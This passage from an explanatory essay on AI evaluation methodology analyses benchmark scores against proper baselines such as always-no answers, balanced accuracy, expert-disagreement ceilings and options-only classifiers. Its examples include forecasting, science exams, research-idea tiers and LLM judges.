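How good these figures are depends on the share of accepted papers. If 32% were accepted, always rejecting would score 68%, more than the MiniMax version. At 44%, always rejecting would score 56%, and all three systems would beat it easily. Vats and colleagues also report the rank correlation between each system's scores and the average human rating, which is 0.57 for the DeepSeek version, 0.51 for Stanford Reviewer and 0.48 for the MiniMax version. This measure doesn't depend on where the line between "accept" and "reject" falls, and it puts the three in the same order.

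### Forecasting discoveries with CUSP

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) decided how common each class would be in CUSP, their test of scientific forecasting, whereas in peer review the conference decides. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, they collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, with the rest mainly popular AI papers. GPT-4o turned the abstracts into questions, including 6,411 that ask whether a particular result will be achieved by a particular month.

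In 2,755 of these questions, the result matches the abstract and the answer is "yes". In the other 3,656, GPT-4o raised a number or added a condition that the abstract doesn't meet, so the answer is "no". Always answering "no" therefore scores 57.0%.

None of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested reached that score. On events after each model's training data ended, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 49.1%. These scores cover different questions because GPT-5.4's training data ended seven months later. The table covers all the questions because the published sensitivities and specificities do, except in the last column, which gives scores on CUSP's four-option questions about events after each model's training data ended. Those questions ask which technical approach will produce the advance.

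| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Four-option accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 57.0% | 0.500 | |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 76.6% | 51.9% | 0.478 | 53.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.6% | 77.6% | 51.8% | 0.476 | 46.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 70.0% | 51.3% | 0.483 | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 39.7% | 49.9% | 0.516 | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.7% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 0.480 | 58.9% |
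| LLaMA 3.3 | 93.2% | 9.2% | 45.3% | 0.512 | 43.4% |

Claude leads GPT-5.4 by 1.4 points on accuracy, but GPT-5.4 leads by 3.3 points on balanced accuracy. Claude mostly answers "no" and GPT-5.4 mostly answers "yes", so Claude's specificity is 30.3 points higher and its sensitivity 36.9 points lower. Accuracy weights these differences by the share of questions in each class, 57% "no" and 43% "yes", so Claude gains 17.3 points and loses 15.9. Balanced accuracy weights them equally, so Claude gains 15.2 points and loses 18.5. If the test had as many "yes" questions as "no" questions, GPT-5.4 would lead on accuracy too.

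The same effect changes the rest of the ranking. Of the six models, GPT-4o ranks first on accuracy but fifth on balanced accuracy, while LLaMA 3.3 ranks last on accuracy but second on balanced accuracy.

Wu and colleagues' main figure is plain accuracy, although they describe it as corrected for response bias, with a chance level of 50%. GPT-5.4's accuracy rates on the two classes average 51.6%, but weighting them by class share gives the published 49.9%. Plain accuracy depends on a model's response bias, so the relevant baseline is 57.0%, the score from always giving the more common answer. The paper does mention that the models fall short of it.

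### Is 0.516 above chance, and does it matter?

With 2,755 positive and 3,656 negative questions, the standard error of GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy is about 0.006, and the 95% interval runs from 0.504 to 0.528. Luck is an unlikely explanation for its score being above 0.5, even though GPT-5.4 is the best of six models and the best of six blind guessers would average about 0.508.

GPT-5.4's advantage over chance is real but almost worthless. It answers "yes" to 63.5% of the results that were achieved and 60.3% of the altered ones, and the difference between these rates, Youden's J, is 0.03. If a research funder backed every project that GPT-5.4 expected to succeed, from a list with CUSP's mix of claims, 44.2% of those projects would succeed, compared with 43.0% of projects picked at random.

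Four of the models score three to five standard errors below chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" to 26.6% of the real results and 30.0% of the altered ones. Altered claims are supposed to be harder to achieve, so even a mediocre forecaster should answer "yes" more often to the real results.

Two of Wu and colleagues' examples suggest a reason. In the real result, a thin film blocks about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference at a thickness of one micrometre and about 80 at 1.9 micrometres, and also works with USB drives and flexible diodes. The altered version raises the numbers to 75 and 85 but leaves out the devices. Each extra condition makes a claim less likely, so a forecaster who counts conditions may well find the altered version more plausible.

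In the other example, the real claim is that certain opioid-like drugs strengthen the painkilling effects of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing two kinds of side effect. The altered claim is shorter and mentions no side effects. GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "no" to the real claim and "yes" to the altered one. Two examples can't show how common this is, but an evaluator could check by comparing the number of conditions in the real and altered claims.

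### Are the altered claims fair "no" questions?

A "no" label means only that the paper's abstract doesn't support the claim. GPT-4o wrote the altered claims, and another model, Grok-3, then compared each one with the abstract, under instructions to use no outside knowledge. A claim labelled "no" could still be true if another team had achieved the result by the same date, or if the paper itself reports it outside the abstract.

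According to one abstract, for certain metal catalysts, interactions between metal atoms matter more than the effects of the oxide underneath. The altered question is whether a method will show this for particles smaller than two nanometres. GPT-5.4, with web access, found the paper and answered "yes". Wu and colleagues count this as a missed constraint, but nothing in the abstract shows that the claim is false for small particles.

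Human reviewers agreed with 93.7% of the automatic checker's decisions to keep a yes-or-no question. They saw the same abstracts and used the same criteria as the checker, so their agreement doesn't show whether the claims were actually false.

Two other results suggest that the yes-or-no questions measure something besides forecasting. On 500 events, Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web with no date limit, so it could look up what had happened. It got 95.6% of the four-option questions right but only 59.9% of the yes-or-no questions, about three points above always answering "no". It also scored only about 50% on the 4,577 yes-or-no questions about events from before its training data ended, some of which it had probably read about. A model that overlooks small changes to a claim would produce this pattern, and so would a faulty answer key. The published results don't distinguish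 between these explanations.

The mix of "yes" and "no" answers is also far from real life. Very few detailed claims about what a method will achieve by a given month come true, so a sensible forecaster who isn't told the mix would say "no" to nearly everything. That forecaster would score about 57% on accuracy and 0.50 on balanced accuracy, however much science it knew. GPT-5.4 cited the low success rate of such claims when it rejected the real opioid result.

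A fairer "no" question would describe something that people tried and failed to achieve by a certain date. CUSP has a few questions close to this, based on 59 results from public AI leaderboards. One asks whether any system would reach 90% on a programming benchmark by June 2025, which anyone can check against the published scores.

All six models score far above chance on the four-option questions. GPT-5.4's 79.2% rescales to 0.72, compared with 0.03 for its yes-or-no answers. The four-option scores also rank the models in a plausible order, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the top and LLaMA 3.3 last, whereas LLaMA ranks second by balanced accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise how an advance might happen but can't tell whether it will. But part of the gap may come from the questions, because an altered claim can differ from the real one by a few decibels, while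 the four options describe different methods.

None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026. The closest evidence on newer models is the study by Igoe and colleagues, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did well above chance at ranking biological hypotheses. But the models saw the results of related experiments first, so the study doesn't show how they would do on CUSP.

### People on the same questions

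Wu and colleagues tested people and GPT-4o on questions about 100 advances in AI, giving both the same evidence from a web search that stopped at GPT-4o's cutoff date. People got 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%, which suggests that GPT-4o's near-chance score was not because the questions were impossible to answer. On the four-option questions, people got 67.0% right and GPT-4o got 40.0%.

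If the sample had 100 yes-or-no questions, the 95% interval around the human score would be about 64% to 82%, above the 57% for always answering "no". So at least some of the questions contain a usable signal.

The comparison probably favours people, though, because they answered after many of the advances had already happened. They had to skip any they recognised, but they may still have known roughly how fast AI had progressed since, which GPT-4o could not have known. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some familiarity may remain. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models in the study, and GPT-5.4 scored 26 points higher on the four-option questions overall, so the human lead over GPT-4o doesn't show that people outperform AI in general.

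CUSP also has a baseline that no forecaster could have used. For questions about when an advance would be published, each answer earns e^(−0.1d) points, where d is the error in months. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.270, while always answering with the average publication date of the events after its cutoff would have scored 0.857. The baseline scores so well because those events all fell within the seven months from September 2025 to March 2026, so a date in the middle is never far off. A forecaster in August 2025 could not have known that the list of events would end in March. Always rejecting papers is a fairer baseline, because forecasters know that top conferences turn down most submissions.

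### When the experts disagree

Baselines set the lower reference point for a score. If experts supply the correct answers and often disagree, nobody can reach 100%, the usual upper reference point. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models this with a biased coin. Suppose the key is the majority opinion and each expert agrees with it with probability p. Another expert's expected accuracy is then p, however skilled that expert is. A doctor who marks 100 cases will almost certainly get at least 80 right if p is 0.9, but has almost no chance of doing so if p is 0.6.

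A coin toss scores 50% whether or not experts agree on a case. Experts beat it by 40 points on cases where they agree and by 10 points where they don't, so a weak system can look as good as a doctor if a test has enough disputed cases.

Elangovan and colleagues scored three radiologists and several AI models on 500 chest X-rays, each examined for 12 conditions. The answer key was the majority opinion of five other radiologists. The three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where all five agreed and 63% where the five split three to two.

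Splitting the X-rays by how much the radiologists agreed changes the comparison with AI. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists' F1 over all X-rays was 0.68, close to the 0.66 of Google's Gemini 3, but they led by 0.35 on the X-rays where all five of them agreed. For spotting medical devices such as tubes, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the unanimous X-rays, more than 0.20 ahead of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On the most disputed X-rays, they scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76.

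Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when the overall score is under 80%. The advice is sound, but F1 is a poor choice for comparing the levels because it depends on the share of X-rays that show a condition, which differs between them. Reporting balanced accuracy at each level, with the number of X-rays in each class, would avoid this problem. Some levels are also very small, such as the most disputed one for pneumonia, which has only 22 X-rays.

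They also reanalysed about 200,000 mammograms from Germany's screening programme, in which two doctors read each image and a third settles disagreements. For disputed images, they simulated another doctor by picking one of the existing opinions at random. This simulated doctor was 67% accurate because two of the three opinions match the outcome. Its F1 of 0.48 implies that about 23% of the disputed images were finally judged "suspicious", so always answering "normal" would score 77%. A real expert can score lower than a constant answer simply because the cases are disputed.

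However, expert agreement isn't always a ceiling for a machine, because a system that predicts the typical opinion can match the key more often than a single expert does. To see by how much in the NeurIPS experiment, suppose each paper has its own probability p that a committee would accept it. Two committees agree on the paper with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a system that is given p and always picks the more likely decision is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

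The committees agreed on 73% of papers. If all papers were equally contentious, each would have either an 84% or a 16% chance of acceptance, and the best possible system would match a committee's decision 84% of the time. At the other extreme, 54% of papers would have a 50% chance of acceptance, the rest would be certain to be accepted or rejected, and the best possible system would score 73%. Every other pattern gives a limit between these two.

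Always rejecting also scores about 73% on those papers, so even a perfect predictor could beat it by at most 11 points of accuracy, and perhaps by none. This is another reason to report balanced accuracy for peer review, where the committees score 0.66, clearly above the 0.50 of a system that ignores the papers.

The ceiling applies only when the answer key is made up of opinions. A later biopsy can show which radiologist was right, and a forecast about a published result eventually has a definite answer, no matter how much the forecasters disagreed.

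Splitting the papers by how much the human reviewers agreed would also help to interpret the Automated Reviewer's main weakness, which is that it accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. These may be borderline papers that another committee would have accepted, or papers that every human reviewer wanted to reject. Accepting the second kind would be a much more serious mistake. ICLR publishes its reviewers' individual scores, so an evaluator could calculate the false positive rate separately for each group.

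## Multiple-choice exams and ranked categories

GPQA is a science exam with four options per question, which PhD-level experts wrote so that a web search would not give away the answers. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts scored 70%. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators now mostly use the 198 hardest questions, known as GPQA Diamond. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%.

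The table rescales each score against the 25% expected from random guessing. The last column assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

| Test-taker | Score | Rescaled score | Points from lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | 34% | 0.12 | 22 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 39% | 0.19 | 20 |
| Experts | 70% | 0.60 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2, 2025 | 92% | 0.89 | 3 |
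| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 96.3% | 0.95 | 1 |

GPT-4 got 61% of the questions wrong, so the correction for guessing subtracts a third of that, 20 points, or about half of its score. Its raw accuracy was more than half the experts', but its corrected score was less than a third of theirs. GPT-5.2 got 8% wrong, so its correction is under three points.

The expert score is less certain than it appears in the table. Artificial Analysis gives 65%, which rescales to 0.53. The GPQA paper also reports 65%, in a passage Belshaw quotes on a blog, and describes many of the experts' errors as mistakes on very hard questions rather than disputes about the answer. A model could therefore plausibly score far above the experts even if the answer key is correct.

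At the top of the leaderboard, sampling noise now matters more than guessing. A score of 96.3% on 198 questions means about seven wrong answers, with a 95% interval of about 93% to 98%. The third-place model, at 95.3%, is two questions behind. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), four or five questions separated the first and tenth models on 1 September. Vals AI has stopped running the exam on new models because the scores have saturated.

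### From four options to ten

MMLU, a broad knowledge test, also has four options per question. Many of its questions come from human exams such as the US medical licensing exam. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong ones (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*).

Going from four options to ten lowers the chance level from 25% to 10%. A model that knows half of the answers and guesses the rest would score 62.5% with four options and 55% with ten. A model that knows 90% would drop only from 92.5% to 91%. The lower chance level can therefore reduce a score by at most 15 points, and only if the model knows none of the answers. If a model's score falls further, the questions or the options must have become harder.

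MMLU-Pro has more answer options than MMLU and harder questions. According to Artificial Analysis, MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions are at graduate level and need deeper reasoning. The difference between a model's MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores therefore doesn't measure the effect of the extra options alone.

The more plausible the extra options are, the more difficulty they add. A student who can rule out two of the original four options and guesses between the others scores 50% on average, or 0.33 rescaled. If the six new options all look plausible, the student with the same knowledge must guess among eight and scores 12.5%, or 0.03 rescaled. If all six are obviously wrong, the student still scores 50% with the same knowledge, but the rescaled score rises to 0.44 because the chance level has dropped.

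### Research ideas in four tiers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, built a four-option test from 120 management papers published after June 2025. They reduced each paper to a short pitch that gave the research question and theoretical framing but no methods or results. Models and people then placed each pitch in one of four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair or limited. The correct answer was the tier of the journal that had published the paper.

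Each tier has 30 pitches, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and every blind strategy averages 25%.

| | Accuracy | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 frontier models, March 2026 | 31.1% | 0.08 |
| Average single expert | 36.2% | 0.15 |
| Best of the 11 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% | 0.18 |
| Majority vote of experts, ties left out | 41.6% | 0.22 |
| Worst fine-tuned model (GPT-4.1) | 55.0% | 0.40 |
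| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% | 0.46 |

The fine-tuned models had further training on 4,479 other management pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier. The best of them has only 4 billion parameters. On 120 items, a score needs to reach 32.5% to be significantly better than guessing, and the average frontier model scores just below that.

The frontier models put most pitches into one or two tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches into one tier, and six of the 11 models never answered "limited". GPT-5.5, which Gong and colleagues tested in May, used only "strong" and "fair" and scored 27.1%.

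Putting too many pitches into one tier limits a model's accuracy. Each tier holds 30 of the 120 pitches, so a model that uses only two tiers can get at most 60 right, however good its judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 put about 104 pitches into one tier, and at most 30 of those can be right. Even if it got all the others right, it would score 38%.

Gong and colleagues point out that the 11 models' average macro-F1, 0.234, is below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. But macro-F1 is lower when answers are concentrated in a few tiers, and always giving the same tier, which takes no skill, scores only 0.10 here. An average below 0.25 therefore doesn't mean the models did worse than a system with no skill.

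A model that puts most pitches in the same few tiers may still tell good pitches from bad ones. Gong and colleagues also showed some of the models two pitches at a time and asked which was better, where chance is 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 77.3% of 300 pairs and GPT-5.2 on 78.7%. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning was right on 76.0%, although it was at chance when it had to name the tier. Fine-tuning raised its score on pairs to 84.3%.

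Much of the gain from fine-tuning therefore seems to come from learning where to draw the lines between tiers. As a rough check, suppose a model's estimate for each pitch is the true tier plus normally distributed noise. A model that orders 77% of pairs correctly would then put about 44% of pitches in the right tier with the lines in the best places, well above the 31.1% average. The same calculation for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gives about 52%, close to its actual 55.0%. The 44% could be somewhat too high, because comparing two pitches side by side may be easier than judging one alone.

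The experts agreed on exact tiers little more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.047. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for near misses, was higher at 0.307. The experts shared a rough sense of which pitches were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places.

Accuracy treats rating a pitch one tier off the same as rating it three tiers off. An evaluator could instead report the average distance from the correct tier, but that changes the baseline. With four equally common tiers, guessing uniformly is off by 1.25 tiers on average, always answering "strong" or always answering "fair" is off by 1.0, and always answering "exceptional" is off by 1.5. Under this metric, an unsure system does best by choosing a middle tier, as several of the frontier models did.

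The 48 journal editors and editorial board members on the expert panel rated eight pitches each. Each pitch got only 3.2 ratings on average, so ties were common. Gong and colleagues left out the 31 tied pitches and scored the panel's vote on the other 89, where it was correct for 37.

The models had to answer all 120 pitches. If the ties counted as wrong, the experts would score 30.8%. If a coin toss settled each tie and the correct tier were always among those tied, they would score at most 43.8%. Either way, the best fine-tuned model is ahead by at least 15 points, but the experts' lead over the average frontier model could disappear, depending on how the ties are scored. The ties also suggest that these pitches were harder to judge, so leaving them out probably overstates the experts' accuracy.

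Each pitch's tier is that of the journal that published the paper, and a weak idea can appear in a prestigious journal or a good idea in a minor one. Gong and colleagues call the tiers a proxy for how a field evaluates work, and warn that models trained on them may inherit a preference for incremental research and dominant approaches. Every pitch comes from a published paper, so the test contains no ideas that journals rejected outright or that failed before anyone wrote them up.

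The standard also changes over time. When Gong and colleagues trained one of the models on papers from 2015 to 2020, its accuracy on the 2025 pitches was 46.7%, compared with 58.3% after training on recent papers. Training on the older papers made it answer "exceptional" about 50% too often. In a tier test with equal classes, an evaluator can detect this response bias only by checking how often the model gives each answer.

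### Three answer formats in one score

For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models and a group of human experts to predict the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, such as how much a device would drift over 16 minutes. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and the experts about 20%. On a four-option exam, where guessing scores 25% on average, these scores would be at about chance or below.

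Only 40% of the 405 tasks are multiple choice, with three or four options each. Another 32% require a written answer, and 28% a number within an accepted range. A random guesser would get a quarter to a third of the multiple-choice tasks right and almost none of the others, so the chance level for the whole test is between 10% and 13%.

| | Score | Rescaled, chance level 10% | Rescaled, chance level 13.3% |
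|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring model | 14% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Human experts | 20% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Highest-scoring model | 26% | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The true chance level could be a little higher, because someone who guesses a sensible round number will sometimes land in the accepted range. It could also be lower if some multiple-choice tasks have more than one correct option, as the scoring description allows.

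The experts' scores in the three sciences, 23.15%, 26.00% and 8.82%, are consistent with 82 correct answers out of 405, which gives their overall score a standard error of two points. The best model leads them by about six points, only about two standard errors of the difference, and picking the best of 15 models tends to inflate that lead.

Sehwag and colleagues think the experts' main advantage is knowing when they can make a prediction. People rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the tasks they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models scored about 20% whatever their own ratings. The 5% is below the chance level for the whole test, which suggests that the tasks rated least feasible included few multiple-choice ones. If people rated the multiple-choice tasks as more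 feasible, part of the rise in accuracy would come from the answer format.

When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice tasks and asked for written answers, accuracy fell for essentially every family of models. Part of the drop comes from the loss of lucky guesses, and the rest from the loss of other help the options gave the models.

### Scores without reading the question

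One of SciPredict's multiple-choice tasks is about copper that lasers have heated and compressed. The shock waves are uneven in option A and flat in B, C and D. Two features of the copper's X-ray spectrum move in the same direction in B and C, and one of those features moves towards the blue in B and D. B, the right answer, has the most in common with the other options. A test-taker who knows no physics could find it this way, because people who write wrong options often start from the right one and change a detail at a time. The same method fails on a task about monkeys in the benchmark, where it leads to D but the answer is C.

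A partial-input baseline measures how well a system can score from such clues alone. The evaluator hides part of each item, usually the question, and scores the system on what remains. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on. The last two columns show a raw score of 60% adjusted for the chance level and for the options-only score.

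| Benchmark | Chance level | Options only | 60%, rescaled from chance | 60%, rescaled from options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Going from four options to ten lowered the chance level by 15 points, but the options-only score rose by two. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the cause is wrong options written by language models, which seem easier to tell apart from the right ones. In a version of MMLU whose questions and options all came from a language model, the options-only score was 61%. The effect also appears on other benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA v2, a two-option test of common misconceptions, where the options-only score was 83%.

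These rates are somewhat too high as a baseline for an ordinary model, because the classifier learned the clues from other items in the same benchmark. The same Qwen3-4B without this training got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The right baseline for a model is therefore somewhere between chance and the trained classifier's score, depending on how much the model has learned about the benchmark's style. Some of the options-only score may also reflect real knowledge, since an expert can sometimes rule out an option that makes no sense on its own.

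Chandak and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on the share of items that a system can solve without seeing the question. The rates are slightly too high for that, because they include lucky guesses. Corrected for chance, the 41% on MMLU-Pro becomes 0.34.

Models can also exploit clues as simple as option length. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) lengthened either the correct option or the wrong ones in MMLU questions. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, scored 60.3% on the original questions, 89.0% when the correct option was longer and 36.3% when the wrong ones were. GPT-4o's score changed much less, from 85.2% to 89.7% and 83.3% respectively. An evaluator can check for this clue without running a model by scoring the rule "always pick the longest option".

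*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses two other checks. The first is a question-blind baseline that picks the option that was most often correct in the training data, and it gets 28.1% of 3,842 medical questions right. The second pairs each question with the options from a different question. A model that relies on the question should then fall to chance, while one that relies on clues in the options would still score above it.

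A partial-input baseline would also help to interpret CUSP, the forecasting test on which GPT-5.4 got 79.2% of the four-option questions right. A language model wrote the options, so clues in them may account for some of that score.

Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the options. In their method, answer matching, the model answers in its own words and a second model checks the reply against the correct answer. They compared this with multiple choice on hard mathematics problems, using a program that verifies answers by fixed rules as the standard. Agreement with the standard, on a scale like kappa's, was 0.97 for answer matching with a small checking model and 0.26 for multiple choice. Of the wrong verdicts from multiple choice, 85% gave credit to a model that couldn't produce the answer without the options.

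Without options, the chance level is close to zero, but the checking model's mistakes now affect the score. The method also needs questions that have one clear answer without the options, which rules out questions such as "which of the following is true?"

### Predicting a judge's verdict from the rubric

An AI judge's verdict on a HealthBench criterion should depend on the reply it is marking. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict the verdict from the text of the criterion, without the reply or the conversation. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, and four other small models wrote the replies.

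| Model that wrote the replies | Classifier's balanced accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.80 | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.82 | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| MedGemma | 0.87 | 88.6% | 83.4% |
| MedLlama | 0.88 | 90.0% | 78.3% |

The classifier's balanced accuracy is far above the 0.50 of a constant answer for all four models. On plain accuracy, it seems to beat the constant answer for only two, because the judge's verdicts are lopsided. (The constant answers here are for the larger of two HealthBench sets. Bagaria and colleagues don't name the set behind the classifier's scores, but the narrow margins of error fit the larger one.)

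The result could arise even if the judge marked every reply correctly, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and a classifier could predict "not met" for the demanding ones. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also ran a paired test on 493 criteria. For each criterion, they had a model write one reply that met it and one that broke it, and the judge marked both.

| Judge's verdicts on the two replies | Share of pairs |
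|---|---|
| Both correct | 37.7% |
| "Met" for both | 21.7% |
| "Not met" for both | 22.7% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% |

The judge's Youden's J is 0.377 − 0.178 = 0.20, so its balanced accuracy is 0.60. Some of the replies may not have met or broken the criterion as intended, although Bagaria and colleagues checked them by hand. In another test, they kept the reply and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The judge should have changed its verdict, but did so in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's replies and 32.2% for Llama's.

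These tests show that a judge should be compared with a classifier that sees only the criteria. If that classifier can match the doctors' verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 0.80, a judge's score of 0.80 doesn't show that it reads the replies. The tests don't show that HealthBench's own scores are unreliable, because they used Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, and HealthBench uses GPT-4.1.

### Questions kept because models got them wrong

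When the options contain clues, a model can score above 1/k, the chance rate for k options, without knowing the subject. Adversarial filtering, which removes questions that models get right, can lower scores.

Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 four-option questions and tries them on model A, which knows 600 of the answers and guesses the rest. It gets about 700 right. The evaluator drops those and publishes the other 300, none of which model A knew. If model A guesses again, it will score about 25%, and if it repeats its earlier answers, it will score 0. Model B also knows 60% of the answers, but independently of which ones model A knows, so it will score about 70% on the published questions. The two models are equally good, but their scores differ by at least 45 points.

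Real models overlap more than this, because they learn from much of the same text. The filter therefore also lowers the scores of models similar to model A, as it did with the M-GATE grammar sentences, on which Qwen 3-235B scored below chance. It also reverses surface clues. If model A tends to choose the longest option, the filter keeps questions where the longest option is wrong, and other models with the same tendency will score below 25% on them.

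Wang and colleagues filtered the questions for FrontierScience, OpenAI's successor to exams like GPQA, by discarding or reworking those that OpenAI's internal models answered well. They expect this to bias the benchmark against OpenAI's models. The questions have no answer options, so the chance level is near zero. GPT-5.2's score of 25% on the 60 research problems is therefore not the result of guessing, although it equals the chance level on GPQA.

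On the 100 Olympiad-style problems, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 76%. A one-problem gap is too small to rank them. The filter probably lowered GPT-5.2's score more than Gemini's, so GPT-5.2's lead might well be larger on unfiltered questions.
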